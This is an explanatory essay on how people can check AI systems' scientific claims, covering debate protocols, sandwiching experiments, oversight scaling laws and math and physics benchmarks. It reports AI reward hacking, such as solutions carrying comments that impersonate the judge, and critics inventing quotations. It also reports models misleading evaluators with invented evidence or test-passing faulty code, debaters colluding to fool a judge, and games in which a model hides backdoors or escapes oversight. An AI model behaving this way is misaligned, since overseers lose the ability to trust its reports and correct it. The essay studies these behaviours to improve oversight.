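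This is why many physicists have reacted calmly. Huxiu reports that they see the proof as firmer support for something they had long assumed, and its *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026) mentions critics who think the result has been oversold. We would learn much less about the world from an existence proof for an AI system's theory of quantum gravity, because that theory would not have decades of accelerator results behind it. Huxiu also reports that a researcher has already used GPT-6 Astra to develop a new proposal for quantum gravity, which no experiment or machine can currently check.

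### How can an outsider judge the experts?

Most people will never read the Lean theorem, let alone the 1,147 pages. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) that a person can reasonably believe a claim without having the evidence if they have good reason to think that somebody else has it. Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have done all the work alone.

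Hardwig added that such a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. With the Yang–Mills proof, part of the chain ends in software. The committee can explain why the theorem is the right one, but it relies on Lean's kernel to check that each step is valid, and perhaps nobody can yet explain the whole argument. Relying on software is acceptable for checking validity, because other people can rerun the kernel, but not for deciding whether the theorem describes Yang–Mills theory.

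Alvin Goldman asked in *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001) how a novice can choose between experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, whether other experts agree, what qualified people think of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman's list also applies here, where no rival committee has declared the Yang–Mills theorem false and the question is how far to trust a single group.

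A novice who cannot follow the committee's technical arguments can still notice how it behaves. The committee published findings that were awkward for OpenAI, which had approached it, and changed its release policy after criticism. Both are mildly reassuring, though a committee that intended to approve a result could also make small criticisms of it to seem impartial.

Goldman warned that agreement adds little when some experts follow others, so the number of committee members matters only if they, like Babbage's witnesses, are independent. Five signatures on a statement could represent five separate checks or only one, and the committee did not explain in the fourth statement who had checked what. Now that the material is public, a separate group could write its own tests without looking at the committee's, and its agreement would be stronger evidence than another committee member's signature.

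The committee members all have excellent reputations, but not all of them are known for the relevant skill. 4gravitons notes that Gross isn't known for this kind of mathematics, and knows of no direct connection between Klebanov or Nekrasov and the problem. Jaffe is a leading figure in making such theories rigorous, and Douglas has followed progress on the problem for 20 years. So their opinions on the formal statement should count for more than that of Gross, the chairman, even though he has a Nobel Prize.

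Goldman thought track records especially useful because novices can sometimes check them. Someone who knows no astronomy can see whether an eclipse happens when an astronomer predicted it would. Jaffe and his collaborator James Glimm constructed simpler theories in fewer dimensions that have stood up for half a century, and anyone can compile Douglas's Lean proof about the free theory. These are good records in building theories, but the committee has almost no record in judging theories built by an AI system, because this was its first case.

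The committee's interests are mixed. In the terms of interactive proofs, the prover picked its verifier. 4gravitons thinks that OpenAI approached Gross to win the approval of someone theoretical physicists respect. The members also have a reason to want the result to be right, because they would then have helped introduce a historic proof. If some of the uncredited work is their own or their colleagues', they also have an interest in the finding about credit. None of this is evidence of bias, but a company could easily mislead the public if it could quietly try several experts and announce only the one who approved. A professional society could prevent this by choosing the reviewers.

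Before the release on 10 November, outsiders who thought the theorem was wrong could not have shown it, so their silence was not evidence that the theorem was right. They have since been able to object, but a few weeks of silence is still weak evidence in a specialised field. 4gravitons had expected long disagreement about what would even count as a solution. The criticism that Huxiu mentions is about the result's importance, not whether the theorem is true.

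### When the experts use AI too

Physicists now depend on the kind of AI system they may have to judge. In Kagan-Kans's *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (2026), Juan Maldacena, a leading theorist, says he uses OpenAI's models for calculations and literature searches. Witten has credited Anthropic's Claude Opus in recent papers. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin sends one of his old papers to GPT-6 Astra each day, and it finds something to comment on in nearly all of them. OpenAI gives him a free high-tier subscription. Karch is not on the Yang–Mills committee, but arrangements like his are a reason for any such committee to publish what its members receive from the companies they assess.

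Experts who refused all such help would miss mistakes that the models can find. Karch himself had written a subtly wrong answer for a set of test problems, and Astra found the error. But if all five experts consult the same model, they may all miss what it misses. The model that failed to credit earlier work may overlook the same papers again if they ask it to search for missing credits. A model from another company would be a better choice, though it may have learned from much of the same literature.

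Track records also become harder to use, because a physicist's successes from before these tools existed show only how well they judge alone, and the models they now consult change every few months. Reviewers could make their opinions easier to assess by recording what they concluded before consulting a model, which model they used and what changed their minds. The committee did not discuss its own use of AI in its second or fourth statement.

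## Debate between AI systems before a human judge

The Yang–Mills claim was hard to judge, but it had a formal statement that the committee could test, which most claims lack. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. Deciding whether the project is sound takes human judgment, and even an expert would find it very hard to check all of the work. An assurance that a time machine would do no harm would be hard to check for the same two reasons.

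*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested using a second AI system to look for mistakes. Two systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. Developers would train the systems by having them play this game against each other many times, much as the program AlphaZero became superhuman at Go. After training, a system can answer questions without a debate.

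"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska. The other, Bob, says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't hear about beaches or summer temperatures, because each statement has to answer the one before it. The debate therefore follows one path through a huge tree of possible arguments. That path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters play well, so that Alice would have used a better objection to Bali if she had one.

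Debate depends on the hope that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as something to test, since it could be true for only some questions.

### From 64 numbers to one

They also describe a debate about counting primes. In a small version, Alice claims that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are actually 18. The judge can add and can check whether one small number is prime, but has no time to check all 64. At each step, Alice splits the disputed range in half and says how many primes each half contains. Her opponent, Bob, then picks a half where her count is wrong.

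| Disputed range | Alice's count | How Alice splits it | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 19 | 11 in 1–32, 8 in 33–64 | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 8 | 4 in 33–48, 4 in 49–64 | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 4 | 1 in 49–56, 3 in 57–64 | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 3 | 2 in 57–60, 1 in 61–64 | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 2 | 1 in 57–58, 1 in 59–60 | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 1 | 57 is prime, 58 is not | 57 |

The judge works out that 57 is 3 × 19, so Alice loses. Because her counts had to add up, one of them had to include the extra prime at every step, and Bob could follow it down to a single number. Six steps are enough for 64 numbers, and 300 steps would be enough for 2³⁰⁰.

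The general theorem is that, with perfect play, debate can settle any question in PSPACE before a judge whose work grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A judge who sees one answer and its evidence can settle claims with a witness, which have the form "there is an x that the judge will accept". A debate can settle longer claims, of the form "there is a statement by Alice such that, for every reply by Bob, there is another statement by Alice, and so on, until the judge accepts". The claim that a chess player has a forced win has this form, and every problem in PSPACE can be written this way.

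A single prover can also establish PSPACE claims, as in the sum-check protocol, but only when the claim can be written as an exact formula. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the single-prover theorem fails if the computation can consult a black box, such as a person's opinion. The debate theorem still holds, so a debate can end with a question that calls for human judgment, such as "Is this study clearly flawed?", as well as a mathematical one, such as "Is 57 prime?"

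However, the theorem assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power. For 2³⁰⁰ numbers, Bob would need to know the true count in each half, and nobody knows a fast way to compute those counts.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people debated physics questions. Dishonest debaters used several tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, to prevent evasion, the team required debaters to make explicit claims that the opponent could challenge one at a time. But the team found no rule that stopped what they called *obfuscated arguments*.

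To build one, a debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong. They argue that the claim is true and that it supports their answer. They then defend that claim with another chosen the same way, and so on. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected enough false claims to support a false answer. They don't need to know which claims are false, and their opponent may be unable to find out.

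Suppose Alice presents an argument with 1,000 steps, all of them essential. Exactly one is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob knows from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but he can honestly say only that each step is 99.9% likely to be right. A judge who checks 20 random steps has a 2% chance of finding the flaw.

In another debate, Alice's 1,000 steps are all correct, and Bob lies by making the same claim, that there is an error somewhere but he can't find it. If the judge starts by thinking the two cases are equally likely, checking 20 steps and finding no error raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to only 50.5%. To reach 99%, the judge would have to check 990 steps, so the debate would save almost no work.

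The honest arguments in the experiments could look just as fragile. Barnes and Christiano show one that already had about 30 claims when less than half of it had been written out. At the end of such an argument, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim to favour the honest side.

They think there is a more basic problem than the length of the arguments. An expert may know an answer from long experience, while a layperson may need a completely different argument to see why it is right. The expert's experience doesn't necessarily help the expert find a mistake in that argument. An AI system that recognised a dangerous design because it had studied thousands of others might therefore be unable to find the bad step in a simple argument that the design is safe.

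Random checks work much better when a conclusion can still hold despite a few errors. If at least 200 of the 1,000 steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, 20 checks of a failed argument would find at least one bad step about 99% of the time.

### Writing out every step

In *Doubly-efficient debate*, the 2023 proposal by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Alice must write out the whole argument in steps small enough for a person to judge. Bob reads all of it and points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. Alice would have to break down each of the 1,000 steps until Bob could check it, so he would find the false one. The honest debater needs only somewhat more computation than the argument itself takes, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

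Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice searches for studies, leaves out those with clear flaws, and combines the rest. She explains each decision and, for one study she left out, predicts that 75% of human raters would call it clearly flawed. If Bob disputes the prediction, raters look at that study. Alice wins if close to 75% of them call it clearly flawed. Otherwise, Bob wins. If Bob disputes nothing, the judge accepts the result.

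The number of ratings doesn't depend on the length of the argument, but it can still be very large. With the sample size in the published protocol, one disputed step needs about 20 million ratings, even if shifting every rating by one percentage point could shift the conclusion by at most one point. The proof was meant to show that the number stays fixed, and a practical version would have to work with far fewer ratings.

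Judges need to read very little when each step has a definite answer. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a circuit of simple logic gates. One debater writes down the output of every gate, and the other gives the number of a gate whose output is wrong. With a million gates, the judge reads 23 bits: 20 for the gate's number, one for its output and two for its inputs. This result again assumes all-powerful debaters.

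The weakness of doubly-efficient debate is that somebody has to write the full argument. An AI system that writes code would have to explain how and why every piece of it works. Some of what a system has learned may also take impractically long to explain in steps small enough for a human to check. The debaters have to predict human judgments accurately, and those judgments have to be right.

### Betting on the errors

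*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) has Bob estimate only how likely each claim is to be true, which he can do without finding the flaw.

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the claim in question is true. Alice earns more if Bob's estimate favours her answer.
2. Alice says whether that estimate is too high, too low or about right.
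3. Alice divides the claim into smaller ones.
4. Bob gives probabilities for these, including how likely they are to be true together. His new probabilities imply a figure for the larger claim. If it differs from his earlier estimate in the direction Alice named, she gains in proportion to the difference, and if it differs in the other direction, she loses.
5. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat the process from step 2 until they reach a claim that a person can judge. The person's judgment settles the last bet.

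In the 1,000-step example, Bob can say that the conclusion is false and that each step is 99.9% likely to be true. These estimates are consistent, because one false step is enough to ruin the argument. Alice can pick a step and bet that 99.9% is too low. If the step is true, she gains 0.001, and if it is the false one, she loses 0.999. Over all 1,000 steps the gains and losses cancel, so she can expect to make nothing from an error that she can't locate. (In the actual protocol she splits a claim into only a few parts at a time, because Bob's work grows exponentially with the number of parts.)

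Alice could do better if she knew where the flaw was, because she could avoid it and win 0.001 every time. The main theorem addresses this by showing that Bob, with somewhat more computation than Alice, can always find estimates that limit her average profit to a small amount.

The difficulty comes when Alice is honest. Even if all 1,000 steps are true and she knows it, a dishonest Bob can call the conclusion false while giving each step a 99.9% chance of being true. Alice wins every bet, but each win is worth only 0.001, so Bob casts complete doubt on a true conclusion and loses almost nothing.

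The theorem therefore requires an assumption called *stability*. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. In the 1,000-step argument, a 0.001 probability of error in each step can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 1,000.

Now suppose that 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. To cast complete doubt on the majority, Bob has to give each of the 40 a 25% chance of being wrong. An honest Alice can then win 0.25 by choosing any of them, and ρ is 4.

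An honest Alice can expect a total reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels in the argument. With three levels, this minimum is 1/256 if ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 if ρ is 10. Developers might need very many debates to detect such a small advantage during training.

If an argument isn't stable, the protocol may reject a true claim, but Bob can still defeat a false one. The original version defined stability in a way that made the theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and they are co-authors of the July 2026 version.

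### Would a claim at the frontier of science be stable?

A conclusion based on many separate measurements often would be, like the one about the drug. But having many measurements isn't enough. OPERA detected more than 15,000 neutrinos, but its result required every clock, cable and correction in the timing system to be right, so ρ was at least the number of those parts.

Long derivations do worse, because one wrong step can ruin them. A second derivation of the same result doesn't solve this, because the definition of stability has to allow for errors that occur together. Two 1,000-step derivations could each contain a false step even if every step is 99.9% likely to be right. People can check a mathematical derivation with a proof assistant such as Lean. But a new theory of quantum gravity might include long physical arguments that are too informal for Lean and too delicate for prover-estimator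 debate.

An argument that a machine is safe has a similar structure if it rules out dangers one at a time. If the machine could cause harm in 500 ways, all 500 arguments ruling them out have to be right.

Alice needs only one stable argument, so she may be able to replace a fragile derivation with many successful predictions. That would help with a theory that people can test, but not with a claim about time travel with no measurable consequences. Barnes and Christiano expected that many important decisions would have no short or robust argument.

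*How to Avoid Debate* objects to a different assumption, that the two debaters are equally able and one of them is truthful. Its single-prover method has a verifier check a few of the human judgments at random. This works when the conclusion would still hold if a small share of the judgments were wrong. The paper also cites a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation that relies on a black box, so robust arguments are still needed without a second debater.

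### Judges who could not see the text

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment in which the judge was a program that identified handwritten digits from a few pixels. Irving and colleagues report that the judge's accuracy with six pixels rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing agents chose which pixels to reveal.

Later experiments also gave the debaters information that the judge lacked. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had people judge answers to questions about a text that only the debaters could read. They compared debate with *consultancy*, in which a single expert argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Judges were more accurate after debates. Debate worked better and consultancy worked worse when skilled humans argued instead of AIs, which suggests that a persuasive expert is safer to rely on when someone argues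 the other side. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* attributes many of the errors in consultancy to experts who obscured the relevant evidence.

In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges who couldn't see the text. But the advantage shrank when judges could see it, according to a review of this work in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). The debaters had apparently helped mostly by quoting evidence that the judge didn't have. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on mathematics, code and logic, where the judge saw the whole problem but was a weaker model than the debaters. The gains over consultancy were smaller, and debate did not consistently beat asking the judge to answer without a debate.

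A person judging a superhuman physicist would be able to read every page of the physicist's work without being able to tell whether it was right.

### Judges who could see everything

Elasky and colleagues studied that position with newer models on 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles. One model proposed a solution, and a critic of the same strength agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The score gave equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions.

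| Debater and judge | Task | Change from consultancy to debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judges tended to summarise the objections without checking them. Longer exchanges made no measurable difference, because nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. With only five pairs, this account of when debate helps is a reasonable guess. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a later post that adds mathematics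 problems, concludes that the judge also has to be above a certain level of ability. This counts against relying on debate when the judge is far less able than the AI systems.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 judgments from people in five experiments. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words each. Non-expert participants chose the statement they thought was true before reading a debate, and again afterward.

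Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change too small to be meaningful. The improvement after debate is encouraging, but more than four in ten answers were still wrong, and guessing would have scored 50%. The team had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the topic, so the debates corrected some mistakes. In another experiment, the accuracy of groups of judges with weighted votes rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

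AI judges gave mixed results in the same study. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be due to chance. Developers would probably use AI judges for most training, because people can't read millions of debates.

### Training the debaters

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, but most experiments used models not trained to debate. In August 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported the most direct test so far, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, one copy of the model, Alice, wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In the debate version, a second copy, Bob, first criticised the solution and earned whatever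 share of the reward Alice lost. The team knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained such comments. Her rewards kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off and stayed there.

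| Training method | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge and critic | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the correct answers. The improvement of two percentage points is small. The stability matters more, because developers without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and need a method that doesn't get worse if they train for too long.

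Bob also learned to fool the judge. In early runs, his criticisms grew longer until he won almost every debate, and the team had to limit him to 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will usually produce this result unless developers restrict the players. With an even weaker judge, Bob invented quotations and bluffed. Letting Alice reply partly made up for the judge's weakness, although her replies relied on capital letters and accusations.

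*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post by Brown-Cohen and Kenton about the same experiment, explains why dishonest criticism may be acceptable. Developers would keep only Alice's first answer, so Bob is like a lawyer who argues as hard as possible whether or not the client is guilty. But Brown-Cohen and Kenton admit that a word limit might also prevent Bob from explaining a subtle flaw. A claim to have solved time travel could be wrong because of such a flaw.

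The DeepMind team also trained one model to label solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this accurately. But a model rewarded instead for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly. So even a debater that can recognise the truth may have trouble getting a weak judge to accept it.

It isn't clear how much Bob gains from training. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitated training by generating many solutions and criticisms for 28 problems and selecting those that did best with a weak judge. Selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone sometimes made them less accurate, as in Reddy M and Karmakar's experiments. Adding a critic largely prevented this, but selecting the most effective criticisms made almost no further difference. In preliminary runs, however, the DeepMind team found that a critic that did not train alongside Alice was no better than no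 critic.

Prover-estimator debate produced much less promising results in a test by Guan and Hou (2026). In *When Debate Fails*, they trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions, and the models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information. They argue that ordinary training may never reach the honest strategies that the theory describes. But they used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model that sometimes failed to state a valid probability before training, so the result provides little evidence about stronger systems.

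Debate also fails if the two systems cooperate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that already misaligned systems could easily agree to fool the judge. They propose starting debate training early, before the systems are inclined to do so. Someone who receives two finished systems from the same developer cannot do this, and may not be able to tell a real argument from a staged one.

All of these experiments used questions with known answers, because researchers needed them to count the judges' mistakes. For tasks without known answers, Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training with small models and using a more powerful AI as a substitute for the answer key. That would be a useful test of the method, but there would be no more powerful AI to judge a claim from the most capable system.

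## Human graders on problems with known answers

Questions with known answers can test any method of checking an AI system's work, not only debate. Researchers have people use the method with a system that has more knowledge than they do, then compare their conclusions with answers that experts withheld from them.

The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed this design in 2021. It is called *sandwiching* because the system's ability lies between that of two groups of people. In one of Cotra's examples, a language model has been trained on more medical research than any doctor has read, along with much outdated and false material. People with no medical training try to get reliable medical advice from it without asking a doctor or opening a textbook. When they think they have succeeded, doctors grade the advice. The untrained people represent humanity facing a superhuman system, when there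 will be no experts who can grade the answers as the doctors do here.

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues tried a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). Their participants could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering multiple-choice exam questions, or questions about a 5,000-word story they had five minutes to look at.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
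|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| The model alone, at its best | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either people or the model alone. They learned to trust it on facts and distrust its arithmetic, and some restarted the conversation to ask about each possible answer separately, which exposed inconsistencies. But they also became too confident. When their pooled votes reached the maximum confidence of 99%, they were right 81% of the time on the exam questions and 88% on the stories. This overconfidence could be detected only because the correct answers were known. The experiment was also small, with four participants counted for each task. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, so they could learn which strategies worked, but nobody checking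 a time machine would have that help.

Failure in such a test is better evidence about harder claims than success is. If people accept many answers that experts know are wrong, there is little reason to trust their method on questions no expert can answer. Success shows only that the method works on questions like those in the test, with a system that behaves as it did in the test.

### Higher approval, the same accuracy

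Developers often train models by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, which rewards the kind of outputs people approve of. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how this training affects people's ability to judge the outputs. Paid evaluators judged the work of small language models before and after the training. They had three minutes to judge an answer to a two-choice question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own test cases. They earned more for correct judgments.

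In one version of the reading task, training raised approval by 6 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. The evaluators' error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of the wrong answers before training and 65.1% after. For programs, this acceptance rate rose by 18.3 points.

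Nobody had told the models to mislead anyone. The reading model learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence. The programming model earned its reward by passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators usually wrote a few simple tests themselves. It learned to write faulty, harder-to-read programs that passed the evaluators' tests. The models were tiny by current standards and the evaluators were in a hurry, so the percentages don't apply to a physicist who has a month. The mechanism might still apply, and it appeared again in DeepMind's August 2026 debate experiment, which used a much newer model and an AI judge.

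One remedy is to reward a system for work that is easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this on grade-school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A small model, the verifier, learned to predict whether a solution was right. A larger model, the prover, earned rewards when the verifier accepted its correct solutions in a "helpful" role or its wrong solutions in a "sneaky" role. The verifier then trained on both kinds of solution, and the process repeated.

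Over several rounds, people with little time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only the small verifier had judged solutions during training. But the helpful prover's accuracy improved only about half as much as that of a model trained purely to get the right answer. People also became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The game therefore taught a model to fool humans as well as to help them, and developers would have to be sure which prover they were releasing. The loss of accuracy could be greater for a discovery at the edge of physics, because the only solution a system can find may be one that no person can follow.

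### Weak teachers and widening gaps

Another hope is that a strong system can learn from a weaker teacher without copying its mistakes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tested this with a weak model in place of the human teacher. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labelled examples, often wrongly, and the much stronger GPT-4 trained on those labels. The researchers measured how much of the performance gap between the two models this training closed. If the weak model scores 60%, GPT-4 trained on correct labels scores 90%, and GPT-4 trained on the weak labels scores 75%, the training has closed half the gap.

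On language tasks, GPT-4 typically closed about half of the gap, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to keep its own confident answers. It did much worse at predicting which chatbot replies people prefer, the task closest to how developers train their systems. Burns and colleagues also explained why people might be worse teachers than GPT-2. A model trained on vast amounts of human writing is good at predicting human errors, so it could learn to reproduce them. A system that had learned what physicists believe about time travel would give answers they agreed with, whether or not those beliefs were right.

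Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how oversight changes as the gap in ability grows. They had pairs of language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from getting away with something. They rated the models with the Elo system from chess. If the Guard's rating at the game is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

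p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%. A Guard 400 points behind wins 9% of the time, and one 800 points behind wins 1%.

Skill at a particular game may rise with general ability only over a middle range. In one game, two players take turns counting up by one to four numbers, and whoever says 21 wins. The weakest models play so badly that being slightly more capable makes no difference. Above some level, more capable models play better, until they find the winning strategy of stopping at 1, 6, 11 and 16 and cannot improve further. Engels and colleagues therefore fitted each game with a curve that is flat, then sloped, then flat again, or with a simpler line where the data showed no plateau.

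The effect of ability differed between games. In debates, more capable judges did better but more capable debaters did not, which is what an overseer would want. When the Houdini had to hide a harmful function in a program, its rating rose steeply with ability, while the Guard's hardly rose. This result is less bad than the ratings suggest, because stronger attackers won mostly by writing more hidden functions that worked, and those functions were no harder to spot.

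People might try to oversee a much stronger system in stages, using a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Suppose the strongest system is 500 points ahead of the trusted model in general ability but only 300 ahead at the oversight game, and that each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. A direct check succeeds 15% of the time. With one model in between, each check succeeds 43% of the time, but both succeed only 18% of the time. With two models in between, each check is easier still, but all three have to succeed, which happens 16% of the time.

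Applying this scheme to the fitted curves, Engels and colleagues calculated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | What the stronger system tries to do | Oversight succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Convince a judge of a wrong answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a harmful function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | 9.4% |

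These rates fall further as the gap grows. They are poor forecasts for any real system, because they come from early 2025 models playing simplified games, and in the wargame another language model decided who had won. But even the best rate is close to 50%, with a gap typical of that between a strong amateur chess player and a grandmaster.

### Fifty unpublished calculations

Two tests from October 2026 used problems much closer to research. One of them, *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), collected 50 unpublished problems from working physicists, in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and a physicist from a neighbouring field much longer. One problem is to calculate how quickly axions, a hypothetical kind of particle, would turn into light inside a solid. The team supplied a numerical value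 for each quantity, so every answer was a number or list of numbers that was hard to guess and that a program could mark.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and the ability to run code, got 49 of the 50 right, at an average cost of under three dollars per problem. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five systems got 21. Astra failed only on a problem that required finding an equation to produce a given curve. Without web search, Astra still got 46, which suggests that it had memorised much of the physics literature. In two of the three additional failures, it wrongly declared the problem impossible.

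The score looked lower at first because Astra's answers to several other problems differed from the answer key, and Chandra and colleagues marked them wrong. They then consulted the experts who had written those problems, and the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. Each corrected solution matched Astra's answer.

Sandwiching depends on experts who are more reliable than the system, but here the system was correcting the experts. Once the two are about equally reliable, a disagreement no longer shows which one is wrong. The experts could find out here because each calculation was short enough to repeat. Finding a mistake in their own work is much better evidence that they were wrong than finding the system's argument persuasive. If an argument took ten years to check, they might have to judge it only by how persuasive it seemed.

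The corrections may also have made the score slightly too generous, because Chandra and colleagues describe a second review of the mismatches but not of the matches. Two people working separately will rarely arrive at the same wrong number. However, some of the experts had used AI tools to prepare their solutions, so the key and Astra could occasionally share a mistake that was counted as a correct answer.

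### Thirty referees and ten theorems

A program can check a numerical answer, but a person has to read a proof unless it is written in a formal language like Lean. First Proof, a nonprofit run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on theorems whose discoverers have not yet published their proofs. Its *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) describes double-blind grading, in which the referees did not know which system had written a proof. The earlier *First Proof Second Batch*, by Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), reports that the editors gave the proofs random animal names, such as Ocelot and Badger.

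For the third batch, each of five systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems with no human help. First Proof (2026) reports that thirty referees then met at Carnegie Mellon University on 8 and 9 October. Two or three of them scored each proof from −1 to 1 and gave separate scores for correctness, clarity and credit to earlier work. A proof counted as correct if its average correctness score was at least 0.5. Bad proofs could lose points, so a system without a good answer did better by submitting nothing.

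| System | What it is | Correct proofs |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | An academic program that calls models from three companies | 9 of 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's model on its own | 7 of 10 |
| MerLean | An academic program built on OpenAI models | 4 of 10 |
| Siege | Anthropic's program built on Opus 5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Humanize | A program built on Kimi K3, a model anyone can download | 0 of 10 |

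ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888 and Astra's cost $36. Each solved two more problems than it or its predecessor had in June. However, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the two batches, because the problems and the scoring changed.

Only Siege withheld many answers. According to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), it withheld five and submitted five, of which three were correct. That is no better than Astra's seven out of ten. With so few problems this could be chance, but it gives no evidence that Siege's willingness to answer was a sign that the answer was correct.

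The referees also commented on how the proofs were written. In the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues found that AI systems tended to explain routine steps in great detail and rush through the hardest ones, sometimes saying that a key claim follows from "standard arguments". Some systems cited papers for results that those papers do not contain. A reader who checked a few random steps of such a proof would mostly see the careful parts. Clarity was still a weakness in October, when even ProofCouncil, with nine correct proofs, got negative average clarity scores on a third of its answers.

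Even when they had a human proof, the referees had to judge each AI proof themselves, because a correct proof can use a different method. In June, one system solved a problem about random processes with an approach that was new to the referees and impressed them. Nobody had a separate answer key for checking the referees' verdicts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) now uses their reports as the answer key for testing AI graders. It keeps only proofs that every referee called essentially flawless or that every referee sent back for major revisions. This removes the disputed cases, but an error that all the referees missed would become part of the key.

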